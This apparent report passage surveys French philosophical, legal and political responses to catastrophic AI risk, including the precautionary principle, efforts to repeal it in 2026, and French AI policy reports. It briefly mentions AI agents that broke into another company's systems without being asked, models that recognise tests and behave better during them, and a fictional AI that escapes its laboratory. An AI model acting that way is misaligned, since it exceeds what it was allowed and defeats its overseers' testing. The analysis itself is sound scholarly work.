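Mulet-Marquis is closer to those who warn of extinction than he seems. He wants to halt some research on dangerous viruses because a single laboratory accident could cause a worldwide disaster. He also fears killer robots and an AI that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He accepts, then, that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that a machine would cause one by its own will. He reminds people who call critics of AI "Cassandras" that the Cassandra of the myth told the truth and nobody believed her, a reply that those who warn of extinction could also make.

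Jean Vioulac, a philosopher who reads Marx and Heidegger together, gives the bleakest account. In *Métaphysique de l'Anthropocène* (2023) he treats the catastrophe as already under way and traces it to capitalism and Western reason. On this view AI would be the latest stage of an automatic process that began long before computers, and a campaign against one kind of machine would not address the cause. But the explanation covers the whole of modern history, so a government can't use it to judge whether next year's AI models will be more dangerous than this year's.

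### Does the warning serve the companies?

*Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in the CGT trade union's magazine NVO, states the critics' shared argument most bluntly. It argues that research has repeatedly refuted the idea that AI could endanger human existence, and that the belief survives because it lets technology companies steer public debate and influence regulation.

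Researchers have not refuted the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many think the risk is small, but the median estimate in the large 2023 survey was 5%. The claim is about machines that don't exist yet, so nobody can refute it by studying current ones.

AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence. The journalist Rémi Noyon, who writes mainly about the climate, quotes the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, as saying that claims that human-level AI is imminent keep investment coming. In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* (2026), Noyon adds that one could read Dario Amodei's increasingly urgent warnings as nervousness before AI companies sell shares to the public. Companies can also benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

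But the warnings also hurt AI companies by frightening customers and inviting regulation, and some of the people who give them have no product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio is a university professor. People who deny the danger also have interests. According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, LeCun, who says he has no fear of extinction, founded the company AMI Labs and defends open-source AI. Strict limits on who may release powerful models would hurt open-source AI.

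Mulet-Marquis compares AI companies to cigarette makers, who paid experts to hide the dangers of smoking. The comparison is strange for someone who thinks AI's dangers are being exaggerated, because AI bosses who behaved like tobacco bosses would say their product was safe. He could answer that AI bosses publicize an imaginary danger to hide a real one, but then he needs separate evidence that the publicized danger is imaginary.

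Some warnings could be true even if every one of them made money. Companies that sell fire extinguishers profit from the fear of fire, but houses do burn down. A speaker's motive is a good reason to check a claim with someone who doesn't share that motive.

The remaining charge is that talk of extinction hides present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made these participants worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned people more in any case.

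The simplest version of the charge seems to be wrong, at least for readers. It could still be right about parliaments, where debating superintelligence leaves less time for schools. A few headlines are also a poor substitute for years of coverage.

Present and future harms may also be parts of one process. If Sadin is right that people are losing the ability to judge for themselves, they will be worse at noticing when an AI system does something dangerous and at managing without it. His argument is therefore relevant to people who fear losing control of AI.

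### Whether machines can think

Some critics have a more direct reason to dismiss extinction, since they believe machines cannot really think. Pièces et main d'œuvre says that scientists invented the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 to make mere machine calculation sound impressive. Alombert argues that language models compute the most probable sequence of signs from averages of past data, and so eliminate everything new. The question has also divided French social scientists. In the open letter *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* (2025), the writer Nicolas Bonanni accuses the sociologist Franck Cochoy, who had argued for welcoming AI, of doing the industry's marketing.

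Two mathematical results in 2026 contradicted Alombert's claim about novelty. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

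A language model first learns to predict text, but companies then train it further by rewarding it for correct answers, and it can try many approaches to a problem and drop those that fail. After that, the answer it finds most probable may be one that nobody has written before. Alombert could still be right about ordinary use, since most people ask for emails and school essays rather than counterexamples in algebra, and those emails and essays may well become more alike.

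Mulet-Marquis asked a different question, which has held up better. If a neural network produces a law of physics, what will people have understood? If it produces a proof, they can understand quite a lot, since mathematicians can read it. But the committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

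None of this proves that the models are conscious or that they think in the critics' sense. But a virus can kill millions of people without thinking, and whether people can lose control of an AI system depends on what it can do by itself. The critics are out of date on what AI systems can do by themselves. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, the best agent matched human professionals on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. A year later the figure was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The agents are still far from reliable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none of them met the standard it expects of its staff on any task.

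Azaïs writes that a truly autonomous AI would no longer be a technique, because it would have no use. His scheme includes only tools and all-powerful creatures. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were neither. They did something their makers had not asked for, but they were not all-powerful or, as far as anyone knows, conscious.

Noyon grants that writers who predict extinction describe how it could happen, but he objects that their examples don't match their conclusion. The examples are mostly about people who misuse AI, for instance to make a virus, while the conclusion is about a machine that chooses to sweep humanity aside. He compares the first idea to polytheism, where the gods take sides in human quarrels, and the second to monotheism. The objection fits some of these writers, but the July break-in fits neither idea, because no hostile person ordered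 it and no godlike machine was involved.

### The French who fear loss of control

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), where Grey and Segerie work, is the main French organisation that takes loss of control seriously. In September 2025 it helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they will never allow. Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, wants an international halt to developing the most powerful systems. Its members are campaigners with no AI models to sell, so the argument about industry interests hardly applies to them.

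Their ideas come mostly from the English-speaking world. Grey and Segerie cite Bostrom and Ord even where their argument comes closest to Dupuy's. Pause IA shares its central demand with the international movement, which began in the Netherlands in 2023. Neither group's case depends on Dupuy, Jonas or Ellul, though some members may have read them.

Their warnings are conditional, so they do not reason as Dupuy does either. They are closer to Jonas, because pausing means giving priority to the bad forecast while the experts disagree.

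The philosopher Thibaut Giraud, who explains the subject to a large YouTube audience as Monsieur Phi, takes the alignment problem seriously and wrote *La Parole aux machines* (2025) about language models. He comes from analytic philosophy and draws little on the French critics of technique. The clearest link between Dupuy and current work on AI risk is still his co-author Alexei Grinbaum.

Azaïs draws on Ellul and Mulet-Marquis on Anders, and both treat the fear of a runaway machine as a diversion. CeSIA and Pause IA do fear a runaway machine, but they draw on neither Ellul nor Anders. Dupuy, who spent decades studying how to warn people of a catastrophe so that they believe it, plays no part in either side's argument.

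### The debate of autumn 2026

The two camps publicly addressed the same estimate in September 2026. On 8 September Evan Hubinger posted his figure of more than 10%, which *Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité* (2026) called a bombshell. Two days later, in *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), the news site Atlantico asked several French commentators how seriously to take it.

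The French public was already more worried than most of the critics. Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (2026) reports a poll by Public First for Politico in which 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of the six Western countries polled, only Germany and Spain had clearly lower figures. However, "at least moderate" is a broad category, and the results came out less than three weeks after Hubinger's post. Dupuy would probably add that people can tell a pollster a risk exists without believing in it.

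Most of the articles that followed tried to redirect readers' fear to a different danger. Fourquet and Cattan's *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?* (2026) argues that the real danger is what AI does to democracy. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), an article from The Conversation, goes through five scenarios, including engineered weapons and nuclear war, and suggests that the most credible danger may be the slow effect of unemployment, disinformation and division. On the right, Stubbs's *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l’IA?* (2026), in the magazine *Causeur*, starts from the resignations in Silicon Valley and attributes the lack of regulation to American fear of losing first place to China.

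In November, Atlantico's *L’IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l’Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026) reported the views of Marcel Salathé, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. He also links doomsaying to companies that shape regulation to suit themselves, but he thinks the real danger is that Europe will miss the AI revolution. Salathé and the trade union magazine both claim that extinction talk serves the industry, yet they want nearly opposite things, so people can accept that claim and still want either less AI or more.

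Noyon was the only one of these sceptics to doubt his own scepticism. He was joking with colleagues about the chance of everybody dying before 2030 when he began to wonder if they were making a mistake he knew from the climate debate. About ten years ago, critics accused the collapsologists of dramatising, and more careful accounts of slow and unequal damage replaced theirs. But the idea of sudden catastrophe came back in the form of scientists' "tipping points", and he finds it hard to dismiss. He also recalls that many early climate sceptics were geologists, who were so used to immense natural forces that they couldn't believe people had changed the atmosphere. He suspects his own amusement at programmers who think they are building a "god in a box" could be a similar error.

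Noyon is close to the person Dupuy described, who is intelligent, knows the arguments and notices that he doesn't quite believe them. His unease did not make him a campaigner. He later read a plan by the AI Futures Project, the group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and found much of it comic. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, after the American president has a change of heart. They inspect each other's data centres and pause the training of new models. Then each builds its new data centres within range of the other's missiles, the Chinese ones in Canada and the American ones in Mongolia.

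Noyon calls this the funniest part. In Dupuy's terms, it is pure deterrence, which he thought countries had seldom been willing to practise. That reluctance is a more serious objection to the plan than its resemblance to science fiction.

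## The precautionary principle in French law

Worry about catastrophe entered French institutions mainly as the precautionary principle, which has had constitutional rank since 2005. *Histoire et nature du principe de précaution* names Hans Jonas's "heuristics of fear" as a major influence on the principle, alongside disasters such as Chernobyl. Jonas argued that people learn what matters to them by imagining its loss. French lawmakers adopted only part of his proposal. He wanted people to give priority to the worse forecast, whereas the law requires officials to study the danger and take modest measures in the meantime.

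### From the Barnier law to the Charter

French judges first took a precautionary approach in health cases, according to a 2010 report by the Assemblée nationale, and parliament then defined the principle for the environment in the Barnier law of 2 February 1995. Under this law, scientific doubt does not justify delaying action, but the measures must be proportionate and cost no more than the economy can bear. Dupuy criticises this definition in his 2005 paper, but he attributes it to the Maastricht treaty, which only names the principle.

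In March 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, commissioned a report on precaution from the biologist Philippe Kourilsky and the law professor Geneviève Viney. He wanted officials to respect precaution without overlooking the benefits of science. That same month a special court acquitted two former ministers, and convicted a third without punishing him, over the HIV-contaminated blood that French patients had received in the 1980s. Kourilsky and Viney's report, *Le principe de précaution* (2000), assigned known risks to prevention and "potential" risks to precaution. Asbestos would be a known risk, while genetically modified (GM) crops would be a potential one, because scientists suspected dangers but had not shown them.

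In the Bulletin officiel's *Avis n° 2000-01 (mars 2000) sur le principe de précaution*, official advisers praised the report's use of sources but thought its idea of precaution too timid and narrow given the public's existing distrust.

Parliament added the precautionary principle to the Constitution on 1 March 2005, as Article 5 of a new Charter for the Environment. Patrice Gélard, who reported on the Charter for the Senate, had called precaution its most controversial part. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, Gélard (2014) could find no foreign constitution that named the principle.

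### What Article 5 requires

Article 5 applies only if there is a risk of damage to the environment, the risk is scientifically uncertain, and the damage could be both grave and irreversible. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is broader, since it requires only that the damage be grave *or* irreversible.

Article 5 binds public authorities, each within its own powers. Companies and citizens have no direct duty under it, though they must obey the authorities' decisions. The authorities must have the risk assessed and adopt provisional and proportionate measures to prevent the damage. Gélard lists prior authorisation, containment and temporary bans as possible measures. The article omits the 1995 law's phrase "economically acceptable cost", as Le Quotidien du Médecin noted, but Gélard thinks a proportionate measure must have a reasonable cost anyway.

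He also insists that the principle applies only when there is scientific evidence that the risk may exist, so ignorance alone doesn't trigger it. The article therefore requires officials to investigate and act, but doesn't guarantee a particular result.

French courts have applied the precautionary principle cautiously. In 2008 the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, upheld a law on GM crops because officials would monitor the crops continuously and could suspend an authorisation if they discovered a danger. Mayors who tried to block mobile phone masts lost when they cited an uncertain risk without specific evidence. Judges have been more willing to apply the principle to protect endangered animals. Sainteny (2020), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, reports that in September 2020 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, suspended the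 hunting of turtle doves, partly on grounds of precaution. The suspension imposed little burden, lasted one season and gave scientists time to count the birds.

A 2013 fracking case shows a stranger limit on the precautionary principle. A company that had lost its drilling permits argued that France's fracking ban violated the principle. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled that the principle had no bearing on the case, because the ban was permanent and Article 5 concerns provisional measures.

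### Could Article 5 reach an AI system?

The precautionary principle could probably apply to AI in a few cases. If an AI system ran a chemical plant, or helped to design an organism intended for release into the wild, the authorities might have to assess the danger to the environment. DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes' *Exemples de prise en compte du principe de précaution par le juge* (2018) adds that judges also apply the principle to environmental damage that could seriously harm people's health. It could therefore also cover a data centre that might ruin a water supply, but that danger would come from the building and its cooling, regardless of what the computers were used for.

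Loss of control of AI is much harder to bring under the precautionary principle, because the main harm would be to people, and any damage to the environment would follow from it. A lawyer could point to the Charter's preamble, which describes humanity's existence as inseparable from its natural surroundings. The Conseil constitutionnel gives the preamble constitutional value but has ruled that nobody can use it to challenge a law already in force. Sainteny doubts that citizens can use Article 5 for this purpose either, since it imposes a duty on the state without clearly giving anyone a right.

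If a court did accept the argument, the government would have to get dangerous models tested and might suspend some releases while scientists studied them. These measures would be familiar to AI safety researchers. Article 5 could justify a temporary pause of this kind, but not a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Precaution has a wider scope in European law. Sainteny notes that the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice have extended it to human health, food and consumer policy. An AI model that helped people make a pathogen would be much easier to treat as a danger to health than as a danger to nature.

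### Dupuy's objection about uncertainty

Dupuy criticised precaution in his 2002 book, before parliament debated the Charter, and returned to the subject in the 2005 paper. His main complaint, that people fail to act because they don't believe in the catastrophe, would apply to any rule about scientific uncertainty. He also had two objections to the principle itself.

Dupuy traces the distinction between known and potential risks to 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separated risk, where observed frequencies give a probability, from uncertainty, where they don't. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person who chooses consistently acts as if she had a probability for everything, including events that have never happened. This let economists treat risk and uncertainty alike. A regulator who thinks the probability of a disaster is equally likely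 to be 2% or 8% can use 5% as if someone had measured it. Dupuy concludes that precaution in practice usually becomes a glorified cost-benefit analysis.

But known and uncertain risks differ if research can resolve the uncertainty. Suppose that releasing an AI system would bring 5 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. If the risk of catastrophe is known to be 5%, the expected net benefit of release is 5 − 5 = 0, and waiting adds nothing. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, and a year's research would show which, the regulator can approve the system if the risk is 2%, gaining 5 − 2 = 3, and refuse it if the risk is 8%. Her average gain is 1.5, so the delay is worthwhile if it loses less than that. This gives economists a reason to treat uncertain risks differently, and it is why Article 5 requires both research and provisional measures.

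More fundamentally, Dupuy argues that research often cannot resolve the uncertainty. Ecosystems absorb damage for a long time and then collapse past a threshold, so the warning comes too late. Learning more can also make a decision harder, because it may reveal complications nobody suspected. And people may not know that they are ignorant, which he compares to the eye's blind spot, unnoticed because the brain fills it in. The principle applies when officials know that they are uncertain, so they can't always tell whether it applies.

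Chemists introduced CFCs, for example, around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerator gases. Nobody suspected that they could damage the ozone layer until 1974, so no precautionary rule would have stopped them before then. AI resembles CFCs less than Dupuy's argument suggests, because researchers described how people might lose control of AI well before anyone built a capable system. His point about research fits AI better, since testers who learned that a model could recognise their tests and behave better during them would know more about the model but be less sure that it was safe.

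### The drunk driver

Dupuy's second objection is about hindsight. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black, black is the right bet for the next draw, and it remains right even if a white ball comes out.

Suppose a man knowingly drives home drunk. He brakes a little too late at a red light and skids over the pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child there, the law and everyone who knows him will judge him much more harshly than if the crossing had been empty, although he made the same choice. Philosophers call this moral luck. Dupuy thinks humanity is in the driver's position with its technology. Nobody can say yet whether the gamble was right, but people already know that the outcome will decide how others judge it.

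He is right that French law leaves this out. The 1995 definition refers to the knowledge "of the moment", and Sainteny stresses that nobody may judge a decision made in 2000 by what scientists learned in 2010. This protects officials from blame for dangers they could not have known about.

The driver's case also suggests why lawmakers did it this way. France punishes drunk driving even when the crossing is empty, and punishes it more severely if someone dies. A precautionary rule is like the basic drunk-driving offence, since it has to apply before anybody knows the outcome. Moral luck would be a poor guide for a regulator, because a reckless AI release would look wise whenever it happened to go well, and nobody would be left to judge one that caused human extinction.

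### Precaution as a procedure

Defenders of the principle can reply to Dupuy that lawmakers never meant it as a theory of the future. Gélard calls it a rule of procedure, which tells officials what to do when they suspect a danger, and says French judges had read it this way even before 2005. Such a rule has to make officials look for the danger and review their decision as they learn more, but it doesn't have to explain what kind of uncertainty they face.

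In *Le retour du malin génie* ("the return of the evil demon", 1997), the philosopher François Ewald, a former assistant to Michel Foucault, explained why the law needed such a procedure. In his account, nineteenth-century law mostly left people to bear their own misfortunes. The welfare state then used insurance, which works when the frequency of accidents can be calculated and money can make up for them. Precaution is for damage that can be neither calculated nor compensated. The demon in the title is the deceiver Descartes imagined in order to doubt everything he could. Officials who take precautions must likewise treat unconfirmed suspicions seriously.

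This is a good answer to the objection about moral luck and a partial answer to the one about uncertainty. Ewald's demon could suggest any danger, but Article 5 covers only dangers for which someone has evidence. So the law would not cover what Dupuy calls the unknown unknowns. Neither would his own method, since people can't focus on a catastrophe nobody has thought of.

A procedure is weakest against disbelief. Officials can commission every assessment the law requires, file them, and still not expect anything to happen.

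### The campaign against precaution

Article 5 came under attack within three years. In January 2008 a commission on economic growth, chaired by Jacques Attali, a former adviser to President Mitterrand, called for France to drop the principle from its Constitution. The commission, whose deputy rapporteur was Emmanuel Macron, argued that the principle could "inhibit fundamental or applied research" (quoted in Michoux, Allegret-Pilot et al., *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à remplacer le principe de précaution*, 2026). In 2012 the industrialist Louis Gallois complained in a report on competitiveness that people used an excessive reading of precaution to cast doubt on technical progress itself.

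Parliament's own evaluation was kinder. Gest and Tourtelier (2010), in *Principe de précaution*, described the principle as an achievement that needed improvement.

Other opponents wanted to balance precaution with an "innovation principle". In December 2013, a group of senators proposed writing into the Charter that precaution is also a principle of innovation. Gélard, reporting on their bill, found that every expert he heard thought judges applied Article 5 reasonably. In his view, the problem was that the public had mistaken the article for a duty to abstain whenever there was a risk, and he worried that officials were giving up projects to avoid bad publicity. He still supported the bill, hoping that the debate would correct the mistake. But he admitted that the bill could become law only through a referendum and was hardly suited to one.

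Sainteny's evidence suggests that Article 5 has had little effect on lawmakers. The 2018 budget cut taxes on income from shares, including those of oil companies, to 30%, while owners of natural land could pay up to 62.2%. The government declared in its assessment that the main measures had no effect on the environment, and parliament voted for them. If the principle were strong enough to paralyse the country, the government would have had to assess the measures more carefully.

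Several writers have attacked the philosophy behind precaution. The sociologist Gérald Bronner, with Étienne Géhin, argued in *L'Inquiétant Principe de précaution* (2010) that nobody can prove a technology harmless, and that people notice the dangers of acting much more than those of doing nothing. The philosopher Luc Ferry, who criticised Jonas in *Le Nouvel Ordre écologique* (1992) and was education minister in the government that prepared the Charter, has complained that modern societies have come to treat fear as a form of wisdom rather than a childish weakness. The essayist Pascal Bruckner, in *Le Fanatisme de l'Apocalypse* (2011), treated ecological alarm as a religion of guilt that makes people feel powerless.

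Bronner's argument is the most useful for AI. No company can prove that its next model is safe, and if AI could cure major diseases, some patients would die because of a delay. Those deaths would be irreversible too. But a society can recover from a late cure, unlike extinction, and Article 5 does not require proof of harmlessness anyway. Ferry and Bruckner mostly criticise the mood of people who raise alarms. Their criticism may be fair, but it doesn't help in judging whether a particular alarm is true.

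### Attempts to change the Charter in 2026

On 9 February 2026 deputies led by Guillaume Kasbarian, a former minister under Macron, tried to repeal Article 5 through an amendment to a constitutional bill on citizens' referendums. They argued in *Amendement n° 102* (2026) that the principle had replaced balanced judgement with a demand for zero risk in several fields, including technology. They proposed the same repeal in *Amendement n° 292*, to a bill on foreigners' voting rights.

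Farming was the main reason for most of the other attempts to delete or revise the principle. The conservative party Les Républicains promised in March to delete it, in *Réarmer notre agriculture* (2026), its programme for farmers. Inf'OGM reported that on 2 April the head of the FNSEA, the largest farmers' union, called for replacing the principle with an innovation principle. Two months later Édouard Philippe, prime minister from 2017 to 2020, proposed a revision. Feldman (2026), in *Edouard Philippe a changé d'avis*, found it very vague and thought it was an attempt to win farmers' votes.

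The bill that Michoux and 21 other deputies tabled on 26 June changes a single word of Article 5, replacing "precaution" with "responsibility". Public authorities would still have to assess uncertain risks and adopt provisional measures. The French title of Jonas's main book, *Le Principe responsabilité*, also refers to a principle of responsibility.

A bill in the Sénat would instead strengthen the Charter and remove the duty to reconcile the environment with economic development. In the summer of 2026, the environmental group Notre Affaire à Tous (2026) relied on Article 5 when it asked the Conseil constitutionnel to strike down an emergency farm law.

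Article 5 was still in force in early December, when Marine Le Pen, David Lisnard and Bruno Retailleau were all promising to abolish it if elected president in 2027, according to Cittone's *Marine Le Pen, David Lisnard et Bruno Retailleau* (2026). Sainteny expects deleting the article to have only limited effects, because the principle would remain in the environmental code and European law.

### Precaution in arguments about AI rules

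AI has played little part in this quarrel. Kasbarian's amendments mention technology only in a list. Retailleau, who leads Les Républicains, set out his AI policy in an interview, *Sur l’IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans* (2026), without mentioning the principle. He thinks France has two years to avoid falling behind and complains that Europe debates and regulates while American companies invest. But he would take a precaution in the everyday sense by keeping pupils from using AI until they enter the lycée at about fifteen.

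Four deputies from Le Pen's party have used the principle to argue for AI rules. In *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle à l’école* (November 2025), Engrand, Lechon and colleagues argued that precaution should lead France to ban facial recognition and the biometric analysis of behaviour in schools. Article 5 does not apply here, because the harm would be to pupils and not to the environment. The appeal to precaution was also unnecessary, since the deputies note in the same text that such experiments in some lycées had already been found illegal. Seven months later one of the four, Nadine Lechon, signed the bill to remove the word "precaution" from the Constitution.

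## Traces of the tradition in French AI policy

Jonas's ideas entered French law through the precautionary principle, but Article 5 of the Charter barely applies to AI. Any influence the tradition had on AI policy should therefore appear in the reports that governments and parliament commissioned, the people they consulted and the declarations they signed. This evidence mostly confirms that the tradition had little effect on how French officials think about AI catastrophe. But Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technique, probably did influence their thinking about work.

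### Villani's half-sentence on extinction

The present French AI strategy began with a report by Cédric Villani, a deputy who had won the Fields Medal in mathematics. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, commissioned it in September 2017, and Villani finished it six months later. In the chapter on ethics, his team gives half a sentence to AI's existential threat to humanity, calls such thoughts "purely speculative", and turns to the algorithms that choose people's news, loans and job offers. The team names Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil, who write in English about unfair algorithms. It doesn't name Dupuy, Ellul, Jonas, Anders or Virilio in that chapter, in the introduction, or in the pages on automation, policing and weapons, where any of the five would have been relevant.

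The mission's list of the several hundred people it heard includes the philosophers Stiegler; Jean-Michel Besnier, who has criticised transhumanism; Fabrice Flipo, who writes about technology and ecology; and Cynthia Fleury. Virilio, who was still alive, and Dupuy are not on it. Yves Cochet, a collapsologist whom Dupuy later accused of fatalism, is on the list, presumably because Villani devoted a chapter to ecology.

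Loss of control must also have been a familiar idea, since the list includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for warning about it. One member of Villani's team, Bertrand Rondepierre, worked at the state arms procurement agency, which had published Dupuy's report on nuclear deterrence twenty years earlier, so Dupuy would have been easy to find. Still, few governments took extinction by AI seriously in 2018, and half a sentence is too little to count as a considered rejection.

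The Villani report does include an AI that leaves its laboratory, but in a short story by Olivier Paquet, one of several it printed. Researchers keep the AI, called Novice, shut away "au nom du principe de précaution". When a visitor jokes that it might decide to exterminate humanity, the whole laboratory laughs. Novice then seems to escape through the visitor's robot cat, apparently without hurting anyone. Villani's team didn't write the story, but they chose to print one in which precaution looks like the mistake.

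They took weapons more seriously. They noted that private companies develop the components of AI weapons for civilian purposes, and that anyone trained in AI could turn them into improvised weapons. To track this danger of misuse, they proposed an observatory modelled on the one for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They wrote that many experts found weapons as autonomous as a human soldier distant and hardly credible, although these seemed to worry the public most.

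### Keeping the upper hand

Villani's team called one part of the ethics chapter "Comment garder la main ?" ("how to keep the upper hand"), almost the same title the French data protection authority had given a report in December 2017. They worried that a judge would find it easier to follow an algorithm's advice than to justify ignoring it. In the pages on work, they warned against jobs in which people obey a machine's orders and lose control of what they are doing. These concerns are much closer to Ellul's, or to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit's group describes, than to the fear of a runaway machine.

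French law has long contained this idea. The data protection law of 1978 barred anyone from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile, and European law has since adopted much the same rule. In 1977 Ellul had predicted that offices would merge their files on each citizen, but the law resulted from a public outcry in 1974, when *Le Monde* revealed an interior ministry plan to link such files. Ellul and the lawmakers were probably reacting to the same developments.

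Villani's team rejected Ellul's main thesis without mentioning him. They blamed Silicon Valley's dominance for the idea that technology can follow only one path, which they called technological determinism, and urged France not to give in to it. One of their examples was French domestic intelligence's use of software from Palantir, an American data company. They thought the state could still steer AI. Ellul would probably have answered that using software from a French company instead would serve technique just as well.

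Stiegler's influence is easier to see. One heading in the pages on work is "Désautomatiser l'humain" ("de-automating the human"). The argument under it is that if machines take over routine tasks, people can stop working like machines and develop their creativity, manual skill and abstract thought. But some ways of working with AI destroy human abilities, so the state should encourage those that don't. Stiegler had argued much the same in *La Société automatique* (2015). In her dialogue in La Grande Conversation, Alombert credits him and Simondon with the idea that the ability to de-automate is special to humans.

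The passage doesn't cite Stiegler, and other people who study work use similar language, so the resemblance doesn't prove his influence. But the mission had heard from him, and he had sat on the Conseil national du numérique, the state's advisory council on digital policy. Most of Villani's team came from the council's staff, including François Levin, who had studied philosophy and handled questions about work at the council. If Stiegler's ideas did reach the strategy, the council is a likely route.

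### From ChatGPT to the Paris summit

In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced a new AI commission to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed the statement on extinction. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, led the commission. Its members included Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, but no philosophers.

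The summary of the Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024) opens with a "responsibility principle", which is almost the French title of Jonas's main book. Jonas saw responsibility as a reason to hold back, whereas the commission wanted it "so that innovation contributes to a collective project". "Responsibility principle" has probably just become an ordinary phrase in French. The summary goes on to humanism, AI's economic potential and the "worrying weakness of France and Europe". In another English version of the report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the introduction begins with the point that AI is not new and dates back to the 1950s.

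Parliament came nearer to the tradition in November 2024, when its science office, OPECST, made up of deputies and senators, adopted a report on generative AI. *ChatGPT, et après ?* begins with a quotation from Georges Bernanos, a Catholic novelist who attacked the machine age soon after the war in much the same spirit as Ellul: "Le progrès n’est plus dans l’homme, il est dans la technique" ("Progress is no longer in man, it is in technique"). The report gives the title of his book as *La France et les Robots* ("France and the robots"), though it is usually known as *La France contre les robots* ("France against the robots").

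At the meeting recorded in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), Senator Patrick Chaize immediately followed the quotation with one from Marie Curie, that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood. He wanted people to understand AI instead of being afraid of it. Dupuy and Anders thought nearly the opposite, that people can understand a danger perfectly well and still not fear it enough.

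On existential risk, Senator Corinne Narassiguin called AI that surpasses human abilities an "uncertain and distant" hypothesis and contrasted Elon Musk's fears with Yann LeCun's doubts. She added that people who fear extinction often favour transhumanist solutions, such as Musk's plan to merge humans with machines, and that this should worry everyone because it amounts to denying human nature.

Musk poorly represents the people who give these warnings. Members of Pause IA, for example, want to stop development of the most powerful systems, not merge with them. Dupuy also dislikes transhumanism, but he thinks it makes extinction more likely, whereas Narassiguin's argument gave her colleagues a reason to worry less. One of those colleagues, the deputy Pierre Henriet, sounded more like Ellul when he remarked that AI was developing without anyone mastering its causes and consequences, but he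 was introducing the subject and did not develop the point.

The summary by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin lists 18 recommendations, five of which they wanted France to support at the AI summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, but the United States and Britain refused. The signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul for their work on safety, but their own priorities were mostly access to AI, jobs, openness and the environment. The statement names no philosophers, as is usual in diplomatic texts, but its lack of any warning of catastrophe is more significant. The declaration France signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

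| Document | Closest approach to the tradition | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Villani, 2018 | Heard Stiegler; wanted to "de-automate" work | "Purely speculative" |
| Artificial Intelligence Commission, March 2024 | A "responsibility principle", as in Jonas's French title | Summary opens with responsibility, humanism and the economy |
| OPECST, November 2024 | Epigraph from Bernanos | Superhuman AI "uncertain and distant" |
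| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None | Mentions safety but not catastrophe |

Emmanuel Macron also announced a third phase of the national AI strategy at the Paris summit. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), the state audit court, the first phase was mainly about research and the second about spreading AI through the economy. The court also found that the first phase had covered only part of what Villani had asked for, so even a prominent idea in his report might never have become policy.

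### Philosophers inside the institutions

French officials could still have read Dupuy. He published his criticism of the collapsologists in the *Annales des Mines*, a journal of the state engineers, in April 2020, and his essay on slow catastrophes there in July 2022. Dominique Dron, a senior engineer of his old corps, had prompted the essay when she and a colleague contacted him. In it he wrote that the "trop fameux" (all too famous) precautionary principle was no help with extreme events. He also briefly mentioned AI, some twenty months before the AI commission reported.

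But the *Annales* printed both articles in a series on responsibility and the environment, which people drafting AI policy had no particular reason to read. The articles show that state engineers were still interested in Dupuy, but as a thinker about the climate and nuclear war.

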